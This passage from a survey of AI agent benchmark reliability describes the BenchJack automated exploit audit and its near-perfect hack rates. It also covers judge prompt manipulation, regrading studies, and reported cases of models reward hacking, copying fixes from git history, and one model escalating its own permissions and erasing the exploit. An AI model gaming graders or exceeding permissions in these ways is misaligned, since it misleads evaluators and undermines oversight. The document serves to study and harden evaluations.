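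The stand-in could answer in place of the judge because WebArena sends requests for the agent's model and for the judge to the same configurable address. Even without an attack, a developer who changes the address to test a model on a private server could accidentally have that model grade its own answers. Separate settings for the agent and the judge would prevent this.

To stop agents' replies from manipulating the judge, Wang and colleagues recommend clearly marking where the agent's text begins and ends, removing anything in it that resembles an instruction, and requiring the judge to give its verdict in a fixed format. They also suggest having the judge assess specific claims instead of a whole transcript, and checking its scores against fixed rules where possible.

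### Why an earlier audit missed some of these flaws

In 2025, Zhu and colleagues identified the problems in SWE-Lancer and KernelBench, but gave SWE-bench Verified, WebArena, OSWorld and MLE-bench full marks for isolating the agent from the ground truth. Wang and colleagues built working attacks on all four of those benchmarks in 2026.

Part of the explanation is that the checklist item covered only whether the agent could reach the ground truth. A benchmark could satisfy that item and still have a grader the agent can tamper with. In SWE-bench, for example, an agent can forge the test results without seeing the tests. But another item covered vulnerabilities in general, and under it the auditors wrote that SWE-bench's evaluation process was secure.

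Their recorded reasons suggest that they mainly checked whether a barrier existed. For example, they cited the virtual machine for OSWorld. The later attacks used things the barriers let through by design. SWE-bench has to accept a patch, OSWorld's grader has to collect data from the virtual machine, and a WebArena agent has to be able to open pages. An audit therefore needs to trace what passes through each barrier and what the grader does with it.

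### Which flaws an honest agent could trigger

Some of these flaws give an unearned pass only if the agent does something solely to affect the score. Others can reward an agent that makes a mistake while trying to do the task. In the table, only the KernelBench entry is based on reported cases. The other entries are inferences from how each benchmark works.

| Flaw | What an honest agent might do | Likely result |
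|---|---|---|
| KernelBench: reference result in memory | Submit a program that fails to write its output | Unearned pass |
| Terminal-Bench: empty list of results | Damage software that the tests need | Possible unearned pass |
| WebArena: unmarked text in the judge's prompt | End a wrong answer with a confident claim of success | Possible unearned pass |
| WebArena: answer file | Come across the file while listing a folder | Unearned pass only if it uses the answer |
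| Frontier-CS: shared process | Change a setting that the evaluator also uses | Error in either direction |
| Terminal-Bench: replaceable programs | Upgrade or remove a program that the tests call | Usually an undeserved failure |
| SWE-bench: settings file | Add a settings file to run its own tests | Usually no effect |
| AgentBench and OSWorld: executed text | Submit text that happens to be valid code | Usually no effect or an error |
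| SWE-Lancer: test archive | Nothing plausible | Requires deliberate replacement of the tests |

An agent is unlikely to accidentally overwrite a locked test archive or write code that turns failures into passes, so either one in a transcript is strong evidence that the agent was trying to raise its score rather than solve the task. A KernelBench pass from reused memory is much weaker evidence, because a forgotten line of code can produce the same result as a deliberate trick.

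Automated search can also find such a flaw repeatedly without anyone writing a program to exploit it. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that used language models and evolutionary optimization to write faster programs for graphics processors. Outside analysts could not verify the claimed speed-ups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company then admitted the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. An evolutionary search generates many variants and keeps the ones that score best. A variant that passes by accident because it skips the calculation will also be among the fastest, so the search will keep it and build on it.

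## Automated attacks on whole benchmarks

An AI coding agent wrote most of the attacks on SWE-bench, WebArena, OSWorld and Terminal-Bench described above. The attacks come from a project at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the doctoral student Hao Wang, to automate the whole audit. The system reads a benchmark's code, looks for flaws, writes a program that exploits them and runs it. In arguing for automation, the team says that an expert may need days to examine a single harness, while new benchmarks appear every month.

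### The April scan and demonstration

The team published its first results in early April 2026. It had scanned 13 benchmarks, including WebArena, OSWorld, Terminal-Bench, τ-bench and GAIA, and rated all 13 a critical risk. It reported 45 confirmed exploits. Each was a working program that raised a score, though not always to 100%, without doing the task.

The scanner combined two detectors. In one, a language model compared task descriptions with the tests, looking for mismatches and leaked answers. The other used conventional program analysis to trace how data moved through the code. The team reported that, "after iterative improvement", the detectors found all 50 known flaws in a test set drawn from Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench and KernelBench. This result doesn't show how many unknown flaws the detectors would miss, because the team had improved them on the same 50. False alarms matter less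 for the 45 exploits, since the team counted only programs that worked.

Later in April, the team demonstrated an exploit agent on eight benchmarks. According to Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, the agent solved no tasks but scored 100% on five benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld.

### How BenchJack builds an attack

The BenchJack paper followed in May 2026. BenchJack is a program that directs a coding agent through a three-stage audit. Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Code as the agent for all their reported results.

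To map the harness, the coding agent first finds the script that starts an evaluation, the scoring code, the task files and the environment where the tested agent works. It notes each point where something the tested agent controls reaches the grader. It also has to write a script that lists every task, so that it can later record which tasks a flaw affects.

Next it checks for each class of flaw, V1 to V8. It reports whether the flaw is present, absent or uncertain, and cites the file and line. Ordinary code scanners help find flaws that have a recognisable form, such as a function that executes text as code. They are less useful for logic errors, which the coding agent has to find by reading. Each finding gets a severity rating and a list of affected tasks, but at this stage nobody has confirmed that the flaw can be exploited.

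In the last stage, the coding agent writes an exploit, runs it, and revises it after examining the tasks it failed. The agent then rereads the exploit to check it against a set of rules, and records only the tasks that the exploit passed.

When a benchmark has a working scaffold, the exploit usually replaces only the language model with a program that answers the scaffold's requests with prepared replies. The scaffold and harness run as usual. The program can't solve tasks, so every pass is unearned, as it is for a do-nothing agent.

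Anyone who runs a benchmark on their own computer can edit the results, which would prove nothing about the benchmark, so the rules limit what counts as an exploit. An exploit must start the evaluation through the official entry point, use the default scaffold or a minimal one, and leave the benchmark's files alone until the run begins. During the run, it can use only information a model could see and actions a model could take. The rules also exclude memorised answers, downloaded files and mistakes by the person running the benchmark.

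WebArena shows the effect of the rules. In the team's early April example, the cheating agent was a short program that loaded the answer file at startup, before it received a task. A developer could write that program, but a model that can only operate a browser could not load the file this way. For the May paper, the exploit had to reach the file through the browser.

Two of the May exploits are still questionable under the rules. The MLE-bench exploit downloads the original competition data, although the coding agent's instructions prohibit downloading files. This is the less serious problem, since a model with internet access could do the same. On WebArena, the stand-in also answered requests meant for the judge, which a model under test could not have done. The coding agent reviewed its own exploits, which may be why neither problem was corrected.

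### Results on ten benchmarks

The table gives the detailed counts from Wang and colleagues, before any repairs to the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks the exploit passed | Share | What the exploit relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | 100% | Test results that the patch can alter |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 | 100% | A replaceable script that interprets test output |
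| WebArena | 812 of 812 | 100% | Answer files that the browser can open |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | 100% | Data from the agent's virtual machine |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 | 100% | A replaceable download program |
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | 100% | A score file that the agent can write |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | 99.4% | Answers that run inside the grader |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | 98.7% | Test labels recoverable from public data |
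| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | 89.8% | Test programs and a score file in the agent's container |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | 33.2% | Answers that the grader executes |

Wang and colleagues describe nine of the ten scores as near-perfect and say that only AgentBench falls below 90%. Their own count also puts SkillsBench, which tests how well agents use packaged "skills", just below 90%. The exploit missed nine SkillsBench tasks because the container image failed to load, but it passed every task that ran.

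AgentBench is an exception. The exploit passed all 300 of its database tasks but none of the other 603, which span four other task types. For Terminal-Bench, the main results list 89 tasks but the detailed description lists 241, presumably because the coding agent ran a different or larger release.

### Why a few flaws affect every task

BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws in the ten benchmarks. Most of them affected either a single task or an entire benchmark.

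One attack can work on a whole benchmark because developers write one harness for all the tasks, even though they write separate tests or answers for each. If the harness lets the agent interfere with grading, the agent can do so on every task. The substitute download program in Terminal-Bench, for example, works across the benchmark because all the test scripts call it.

A bug in one task's tests usually helps an agent pass only that task. For example, the April scan found a Terminal-Bench task that requires part of a financial calculation to be written in C. The tests check that the C functions exist but never call them, so an agent can pass by supplying dummy functions and doing the calculation in Python.

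The number of flaws is therefore a poor guide to how far an agent could inflate its score. Suppose a benchmark of 500 tasks has 40 bugs, each affecting a different task, and one flaw in the harness that affects every task. Exploiting the 40 bugs could add at most eight percentage points. Fixing them would remove 40 of the 41 flaws, but an agent could still score 100% by exploiting the harness.

The most common main flaws were reliance on output that the agent can alter and poor isolation. One or both appeared in six of the ten benchmarks. Errors in scoring logic and graders that execute the agent's text were more numerous in the full list of flaws, but exploiting them usually required a separate attack for each task.

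A bug in one task can still affect others, depending on how much of the grading system they share. This happened in OSWorld, where one task's grader executed a list from the virtual machine. AgentBench had a similar bug, but it affected only the database tasks because the other task types did not use that grader.

The total of 219 flaws is less certain than the hack rates. A coding agent reported the flaws from reading the code, and the ten exploits confirmed only the ones they used. The format of the agent's list may also exaggerate the split between single-task and all-task flaws, because the agent was told to write one line for a flaw that affected every task but a separate line for each task otherwise. The class totals are inexact too. Wang and colleagues use the forged SWE-bench test results as their example of poor isolation in one place, but elsewhere list the same weakness under trust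 in untrusted output.

### Why the April and May figures differ

The April figure of 45 counts working exploits, while the May figure of 219 counts suspected flaws, including minor ones. In May the team built one main exploit per benchmark, aiming for the highest score. The rise from 45 to 219 therefore does not mean that benchmarks became worse in a month, or that BenchJack was five times as effective as the earlier scanner.

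The benchmarks also changed between the 13-benchmark scan and the May paper. Only AgentBench, MLE-bench, OSWorld, Terminal-Bench and WebArena appear in both. For the May paper, the team dropped eight benchmarks, including GAIA and τ-bench, and added five, including both versions of SWE-bench. It chose the May set because leading developers regularly used the benchmarks or because they were among the newest for coding, so the ten are not a random sample. An average across either set would mostly reflect which benchmarks the team picked.

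The OSWorld score rose from 73% in the April attack to 100% in the May attack, probably because the exploit was better. The May attack combined several methods, and the April attack presumably used fewer of them. On about 300 tasks, the agent could put the expected file or output in the virtual machine without doing the work. Another 30 tasks were meant to be impossible, and the agent could pass them by immediately declaring failure. Together these cover about 330 of the 369 tasks, or 89%. The agent could pass the rest by running code on the grading computer.

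A hack rate therefore records the best exploit found so far. The 603 AgentBench tasks on which the exploit scored zero might still have flaws that it did not use.

### What an exploit implies about published scores

Exploits inflate a published score only if the model found and used one during its run, and so passed tasks it would otherwise have failed. The existence of a working exploit therefore doesn't prove that any published score is wrong.

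BenchJack has a large advantage in finding exploits because it reads the grader's code before planning an attack. A model in an ordinary run may see only the task and its working environment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that models might struggle to create the same exploits in practice.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, tested whether models could cheat without seeing the grader's code. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks and told them to get past the checks without solving the task. A language-model judge then reviewed the passing runs and discarded the honest solutions, which were about a quarter of those runs. The researchers inspected the first 49 task environments in which the judge had found cheating and agreed with it on all of them.

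The models cheated successfully on 323 tasks, or 16%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 they did so on 13 of 89 tasks (15%), whereas BenchJack's exploit passed every Terminal-Bench task it was run on. The models had also been instructed to cheat, unlike models in an ordinary evaluation.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports a higher share, 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%). Both papers evidently use the same runs, since each reports 3,632 successful cheating runs by the same three models. The difference probably comes from how the researchers counted tasks that appear in more than one benchmark.

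Neither figure is an upper limit, and some graders are easy to beat without seeing their code. All the KernelBench tasks that Zhong and colleagues used share one grader. On one of those tasks, without seeing the code, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 76% of its attacks on the original grader and Claude Opus 4.7 in 61%. On another task, attackers who could read the code twice made their submission look faster by slowing the reference program, but none of the 49 attempts without the code found this trick. It works because KernelBench divides the reference program's running time by the submission's.

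Keeping the grader out of the agent's container probably prevents some cheating, but it isn't reliable for a public benchmark. The grader's code is online, so a model might look it up during the run or remember it from training.

### Do models find such routes unprompted?

Wang and colleagues answer the objection by pointing to models that have already cheated without being asked. One example is the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, which had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. In 24.4% of its runs, the model had looked through the project's history and copied the fix. The corrected score was 76.2%, only about five points lower, so the score fell by much less than the share of runs that used the shortcut.

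METR found that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated in more than 30% of evaluation runs. Zhong and colleagues give the o3 figure as 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, so the rate does not apply to benchmarks in general. Buntz reports that the rate reached 100% on certain RE-Bench tasks where the model could see the scoring function. These models cheated without being prompted to, but they had some of the same knowledge that BenchJack gets from reading the code.

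In a more elaborate case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not solve a task directly, so it devised an exploit that gave it extra permissions and then erased itself. At least one model has therefore produced an attack about as complex as BenchJack's without being told to, although one incident is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) measured how often agents take an available shortcut. Its tasks involve building models from synthetic tables of data, and its designers planted three kinds of optional shortcuts. A judge classed 57.1% of runs by seven frontier agents as reward hacking. The agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. This is good evidence that agents are willing to cheat, but a planted shortcut is probably easier to find than a weakness in a harness.

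Wang and colleagues' remaining example is OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, which found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems examined. This is not evidence that a model sought out the flaws. The percentage also can't be applied to all 500 problems in the benchmark, because OpenAI selected 138 that o3 did not consistently solve.

The reply is convincing for simple exploits, such as copying a fix from the project's history or taking advantage of a visible scoring function. It is less convincing for replacing system programs or forging a test log, where the main evidence is that a coding agent with the source code can do it. Such an exploit justifies repairing the benchmark and checking transcripts, but not assuming that its leaderboard scores are false.

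### How maintainers have responded

Several maintainers have tightened their rules or software, though the announcements below do not mention the Berkeley audits and may have had other causes.

Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* responds to cheating in actual submissions. The maintainers now require a transcript for every passing run, and an agent judge reviews each transcript. A run in which the model exploited a loophole scores zero. If the submitter altered the benchmark or supplied task-specific help, the maintainers remove the whole submission.

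The maintainers had found that one agent contained encrypted solutions. Another agent's developers had uploaded the test files with it, which they said was an accident. A third agent had downloaded solutions from the internet in several runs, and the maintainers changed the scores for those runs to zero. Some published scores were therefore false, but the causes were simpler than BenchJack's attack. None of the listed cases involved replacing the programs that the tests use.

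On 15 May 2026, Harbor (2026), the framework that runs FrontierSWE and SkillsBench, added an option to grade work in a separate sandbox. This addresses the shared environment that BenchJack exploited in both benchmarks, but only for tasks whose authors turn it on. Harbor's *rewardhackbench* is a collection of 1,000 labelled Terminal-Bench 2 runs for testing judges that look for cheating. It includes 469 runs with harness-level cheating and only 154 clean ones, but these proportions are not an estimate of how common cheating is.

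Terminal-Bench 4.0 also runs on Harbor. Its version-numbering rules require existing runs to be regraded when a change to the grader removes a loophole. Otherwise, scores earned through the loophole would stay on the leaderboard beside new ones. In the same release, Terminal-Bench dropped two tasks because their solutions were public.

SWE-bench's maintainers were checking submissions before the Berkeley work appeared. In November 2025, SWE-bench (2025) described a script that looks for submissions in which a high percentage of patches contain the reference solution word for word. The script could expose a model that copies fixes from the project's history, but it would not catch BenchJack's attack on SWE-bench Verified, because a patch that forges the test results doesn't need to contain a fix.

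## Regrading the same work with better checks

Researchers can measure the effect of inaccurate checks without running any agents. They take work that agents have already submitted, grade it again with a better check and count the verdicts that change. Since the work is the same both times, any change in verdict must come from the change in checks.

Suppose an agent's published pass rate is p. Let a be the share of its passes that a better check would reject, and b the share of its failures that a better check would accept. Then:

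corrected pass rate = p − (p × a) + ((1 − p) × b)

If 10% of passes and 10% of failures are graded wrongly, correcting them lowers a published success rate of 70% to 66% and raises a rate of 20% to 26%. The same error shares therefore inflate a strong agent's score and reduce a weak one's. The two shares are seldom equal, though, and most studies measure only one. Adding tests to a benchmark can only turn passes into failures, so it measures the share of wrong passes. Reviewing failed runs measures the share of wrong failures.

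Corrected scores can be misleading if a study assumes that the share of passed answers that are wrong equals the share of failed answers that are right. Zhu and colleagues make this assumption for BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries, where 11.65% of the reference queries in a checked sample of 500 were wrong. Using that figure for both shares, they lower the top entry's score from 74.9% to about 69% and raise the bottom entry's from 6.3% to about 16.5%. The increase is hard to believe, because a faulty reference query does not make a weak model's wrong query right.

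*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends regrading the stored work of every system being compared, including old submissions. If only one system's verdicts change, that system may have used a shortcut, whereas changes for all systems suggest a fault in the benchmark. It also warns that publishing only the new score hides how large the correction was.

### Added tests for SWE-bench

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) regraded patches from 45 agents on the December 2024 leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified and from 44 agents on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original benchmark. GPT-4o read each issue, chose where new tests belonged in the project and wrote them. The researchers ran these tests on both the reference fix and the agent's patch. When the results differed, two of the researchers examined the code by hand to decide whether the original tests had been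 inadequate.

One of the faulty patches, written by an IBM agent, was for seaborn, a plotting library with a function that fits a curve to x and y values. The patch was meant to make the function handle missing data. It removed missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if the two lists then differed in length. The original test never triggered this error because x and y were missing from the same rows. The patch failed a new test in which only x had a missing value.

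The researchers also repaired the harness's parser, which extracts test results from the log. When a Django test's entry ran over two lines, the old parser recorded the line of description, such as "Regression for #9362", as the test's name. Such mistakes affected the lists of expected results for more than half the tasks, though they rarely changed a verdict.

| UTBoost's results | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
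|---|---|---|
| Tasks with inadequate tests | 23 of 300 | 26 of 500 |
| Wrong patches caught by new tests | 170 | 92 |
| Wrong patches caught by the repaired parser | 64 | 79 |
| Wrong patches in total (some caught both ways) | 176 | 169 |
| Agents whose rank changed | 18 of 44 | 11 of 45 |

Zhu and colleagues describe the last result for SWE-bench Verified by saying that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were incorrect. The exact figure is 11 of 45 agents. Scores barely changed, since the 45 agents had 169 wrong patches between them, which is fewer than four each on average, or about 0.75 of a percentage point. Ranks changed because the agents' scores were so close. Amazon's agent led with 55% and devlo's followed with 54.2%, but Amazon's lost seven passes and devlo's lost three, so both ended up with 53.6%.

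### How many passing patches are wrong?

A later regrading found a much larger error. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write tests from the issue, the reference fix and the original tests. The model then loosened tests that depended on details of the reference fix and added tests for relevant lines of code that no test had run. Finally, it wrote deliberately faulty patches that passed all the tests so far, and wrote new tests to catch them.

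The SWE-ABS tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents, lowering the average score by 14.6 points. The top agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches, lowering the average score by 0.7 points. Most of this gap came from GPT-5's initial tests, which alone lowered scores by 10.3 points. This may be because a newer model writes more demanding tests.

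Some of the 2,184 patches may be correct. In one task, Django had to pass a database password to another program. The new test uses a password that is not text, such as a number, and 25 patches fail because they don't convert it to text. The reference fix does convert it, but the paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords, so a reviewer could call the patches careless or the test too strict.

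The researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that those for 53 tasks were too closely tied to the reference fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the main result. Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the average drop to 11.2 points. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that 53 in 500 is a share of tasks, and doesn't show what share of correct patches the tests rejected. The researchers' manual study of 100 rejected patches, which sorted them by type of error, doesn't show this either.

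An earlier study, summarised in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), found that an average of 7.8% of passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified were incorrect. UTBoost's figure is best treated as a minimum, because its tests caught wrong patches on only ten tasks in the newer set. The 19.8% figure is less certain, but excluding the 53 disputed tasks still leaves 15% of passing patches rejected.

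Harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the same method lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points.

### KernelBench's random inputs

Some KernelBench tasks have the same correct output for every random input used in testing, so a program that ignores its input and returns a constant could pass. One task applies softmax, which turns a list of n numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and then takes their mean, which is always 1/n. Another calculates relu(x − 2), which is zero for any x below 2, and the test inputs are all between 0 and 1.

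Tests that use inputs of a single shape and memory layout miss other faults. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a program that KernelBench marked correct. It divides its work among parallel threads and can read uninitialized memory if there are more threads than values to process.

To estimate the effect, they sampled three programs for each of the benchmark's basic tasks, asked o3-mini to look for flaws and write tests to expose them, and checked the tests by hand. They then ran the tests on every program Sakana AI's system had produced. The share of programs graded correct fell by 31 percentage points.

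This figure applies to one system, which is unusual because its evolutionary search favoured whatever passed KernelBench's checks and ran fast. Some of the rejected programs may have originally passed by reading the reference result from leftover memory, in which case the 31 points include some exploitation as well as weak testing. The estimate also depends on requiring programs to work on shapes and layouts the task did not use. That is sensible for general-purpose code, but a programmer might reasonably write a faster program for the one shape given.

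### A C function that the tests never call

In the Terminal-Bench task that an agent can pass with two dummy C functions, the tests of accuracy and speed call a Python wrapper instead of the C code. The calculation has to run at least 1.2 times as fast as plain Python. NumPy, a standard Python library for numerical work, can reach that speed.

An agent could pass this check without solving the task or intending to cheat, for instance by writing faulty C functions and then making the wrapper work with NumPy. Calling the two C functions directly and comparing their results with known values would fix the check. The Berkeley team demonstrated the gap with its own submission and did not regrade stored runs, so the number of agents that passed this way is unknown. The gap affects a single task, so it could add only about one point to a score on the 89-task version of Terminal-Bench.

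### WebArena's matching errors

WebArena grades many text answers by searching for the expected words or by using a language model to judge whether the reply matches. Zhu and colleagues estimate that these methods overstate agents' performance by 1.4 to 5.2%. The word search ignores the rest of the reply, so an agent can get credit for an answer surrounded by irrelevant or contradictory text. The language model accepts some wrong answers, as it did with the 63-minute route.

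The same methods also reject correct answers. *AgentOccam* (2024) describes a task in which the agent had to post a notice giving the date of a meeting. The grader searched for "Dec 15th", so "December 15th" failed. For another task, the grader looked for the result on the wrong page.

*WebArena Verified* is a repaired version of WebArena whose developers audited all 812 tasks. They replaced the word search with comparisons suited to each type of answer, so that two spellings of a date, for example, would count as equal. For tasks that change data, they had the grader check the website's records. Wrongly rejected answers fell by about 11% for the one agent they tested.

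Most recorded failures on WebArena still appear to be real. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) had people review the benchmark's 165-task subset. In the strongest set-up audited, GPT-5.5 failed 102 runs, mainly because it got stuck in scrolling loops, stopped exploring too soon, answered early, left work unfinished or issued commands in an invalid format. Invalid commands are arguably as much a fault in the scaffold as in the model, but the other errors are the agent's.

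### Websites that changed under OSWorld

Some OSWorld tasks use live websites, and their graders find the result by looking for a named element at a particular place in the page. When a site's owner redesigns the page, the grader may no longer find that element, and it then fails the agent whatever the agent did. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section. They report that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the leading open-source agent, by 28 percentage points in that section.

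Thirteen is 28% of 46, so the 28% figure implies that UI-TARS would have passed all 13 broken tasks. It is safer to treat 28% as the largest possible loss. Across all 369 OSWorld tasks, those 13 could lower a score by at most 3.5 percentage points.

XLANG, the group that maintains OSWorld, released a repaired version called OSWorld-Verified that fixed more than 300 issues, including changed websites, ambiguous instructions and unreliable checks. Epoch AI estimated that about 10% of OSWorld tasks had errors serious enough to make them invalid, a rate it considered typical of many benchmarks.

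### Regrading failures on five benchmarks

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026) regraded 150 published runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. The OSWorld runs came from the repaired version of that benchmark. Two language models reviewed the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots in each run. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

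| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Correct work rejected | Task broken | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (desktop) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena (copies of websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena (office software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench (open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. OSWorld's graders often missed valid alternative ways of completing a task. One OSWorld task involved the battery of a virtual machine that had none. On AssistantBench, agents ran into search engines that no longer worked and human-verification pages. WorkArena checks specific fields in a company database, and the reviewers found no wrong verdicts there, although 24 runs are too few to rule them out.

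The overall rate is uncertain because reviewers often disagreed. On the 104 shared runs, which included the hardest cases, their estimates of the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% for one model to 20.2% for one group of people. Without screenshots, the two models found only 8 and 6 rejected solutions, instead of 14 and 10.

All 150 runs were recorded failures, so the study couldn't measure how often graders pass incorrect work. The 15.3% is a share of failures, so it can't be added directly to a score. If an agent failed 60% of tasks and the grader had wrongly rejected its work in 10.7% of those failures (the overall rate in this study), its score would be about six points too low.

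### What OpenAI's 59.4% counts

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also started from failures. OpenAI selected 138 problems by running o3 on the benchmark 64 times, and at least six engineers reviewed each problem. Of the 138, 82 (59.4%) had serious faults.

In 49 of the 82, the tests require implementation details that the problem does not, like the function name in the pylint task. In another 26, the tests check for behaviour that the description leaves out. For example, a task for the mathematics library SymPy comes from a change that fixed three issues. The description covers only one of them, and agents often made that fix but failed because the tests cover all three. OpenAI puts the remaining seven in a miscellaneous group.

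The 59.4% therefore describes tests and instructions that cause correct work to fail. Some secondary accounts say it also covers incorrect work that passes. Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified*, for instance, explains the figure as "correct fixes get rejected and wrong fixes pass". The regrading studies show that wrong fixes do pass on the benchmark, but OpenAI's audit did not measure this.

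The 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If none of them were solvable from the description alone, an agent with no memory of the answers could score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, which left little room for scores to rise.

OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. This audit looked both for tasks that pass incomplete work and for tasks that fail correct work. Engineers found 34.1% of the 731 tasks broken, and for 9.4% the main problem they named was tests that let incomplete work pass. Most of the other faults were overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions, which tend to make correct work fail.

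In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) examined SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of linked programming tasks, and found that 25 of its 98 graded stages had a test that depended on a name or other detail the agent could not have inferred. Parts of the code with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Removing those tests left the overall ranking of 35 published runs largely unchanged, though it shifted scores within individual projects. In four other benchmarks, such tests affected a third or more of the tasks when the instructions came from release notes or a language model's summary, but almost none when someone had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests.

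### Which way the errors run

The direction of the errors depends partly on where researchers looked, as the second column shows.

| Benchmark | Work examined | Direction of error | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Passing patches | Scores too high | 0.7 to 14.6 points on average for leading agents |
| SWE-bench Verified | Problems that o3 often failed | Scores too low | At most 16.4 points |
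| SWE-Bench Pro | Suspect tasks | Both; more often too low | About 30% of tasks broken |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Passing patches on 150 tasks | Scores too high | 16.5 points on average |
| KernelBench | One system's programs | Scores too high | 31 points |
| Terminal-Bench | One task | Score too high | About one point at most |
| WebArena | Matching methods | Scores too high | 1.4 to 5.2% |
| WebArena | Failed runs | Scores too low | 5 of 23 failures wrong |
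| OSWorld | Browser tasks | Scores too low | At most 28 points in that section |
| OSWorld-Verified | Failed runs | Scores too low | 10 of 57 failures wrong |

None of these studies regraded OSWorld's passes, so its scores could also include passes for tasks the agent didn't complete. The tests added to KernelBench cannot reveal correct programs that the original check rejected.

On SWE-bench Verified, the two corrections are similar in size but do not necessarily cancel out. An agent loses the full 16.4 points only if it wrote a correct fix for each of the 82 faulty problems and still failed them all. A model that remembers the answers loses less, because it can pass some of the overly strict tests.

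## What records of real runs show

Evaluators read transcripts to find out whether agents exploit a benchmark's flaws in ordinary runs. The best-known case is a leak in SWE-bench that let agents read the official fix in the project's history.

### The future commits in SWE-bench

Projects like Django keep their code in Git, which stores every change as a "commit" linked to the one before it. To set up a task, SWE-bench copies the project and returns its files to their state before the fix, but the later commits remain in the copy. Branches and tags, which are named pointers into the history, can still lead to them, so an agent that lists the whole history can find the fix, including every changed line.

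SWE-Bench Pro had the same problem. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the container for one of its tasks, on the automation tool Ansible, had 692 such pointers and that the agent could reach the official fix.

Developers often read old commits to learn when a bug appeared, and a coding agent should be able to do the same, so there was a reason to leave Git in the containers. SWE-bench's maintainers had written code to remove the later commits and believed it worked.

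In September 2025, users of the benchmark reported that its containers included later commits, where agents could find the fixes. In a run on a pytest task, for example, the model noted that later versions had already fixed the bug and decided to apply the same fix. The maintainers called the leak an ordinary bug and released new containers without the later commits. They had read many transcripts without noticing the problem, probably because only recent models had begun to use the loophole.

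The maintainers also said that the leak had affected a tiny fraction of runs. They had little evidence for this at the time, since they had made only a quick search and had no automatic way to check old transcripts. But SWE-bench publishes the transcripts of leaderboard submissions, so outsiders could assess the damage themselves, as CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* points out. (CAISI is NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

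### IQuest-Coder-V1 and the old containers

New containers help only the evaluators who switch to them. Months after the patch, IQuestLab published results for IQuest-Coder-V1, the model that copied fixes from the project's history in 24.4% of its runs. *IQuest-Coder-V1*, an online review of the model, attributes the copying to outdated containers that still held the future commits. Readers noticed the copying because the lab published its transcripts. The claimed score of 81.4% put the model ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (77.2%) and GPT-5.1 (76.3%), but a new test in the official environment corrected it to 76.2%, just below both.

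For 500 tasks, 24.4% is 122 runs, but the correction removed only about 26 passes. The model may have been able to solve many of the other tasks unaided, or it may have remembered the fixes from training. Some of the 122 runs may have failed anyway, and any agent's score varies a little between evaluations.

### The same leak in 2026

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) ran SWE-bench Verified through Inspect Evals and again saw a model find the human-written patch in future commits and reproduce it word for word.

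The AI company Poolside tested its own coding models on four agentic benchmarks and found that agents could find answers in the official version of each, through either Git history or web search. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the company removed the later commits from the affected containers and sent its fixes to the maintainers. It then checked its runs with a language-model judge and by hand, and found no significant reward hacking.

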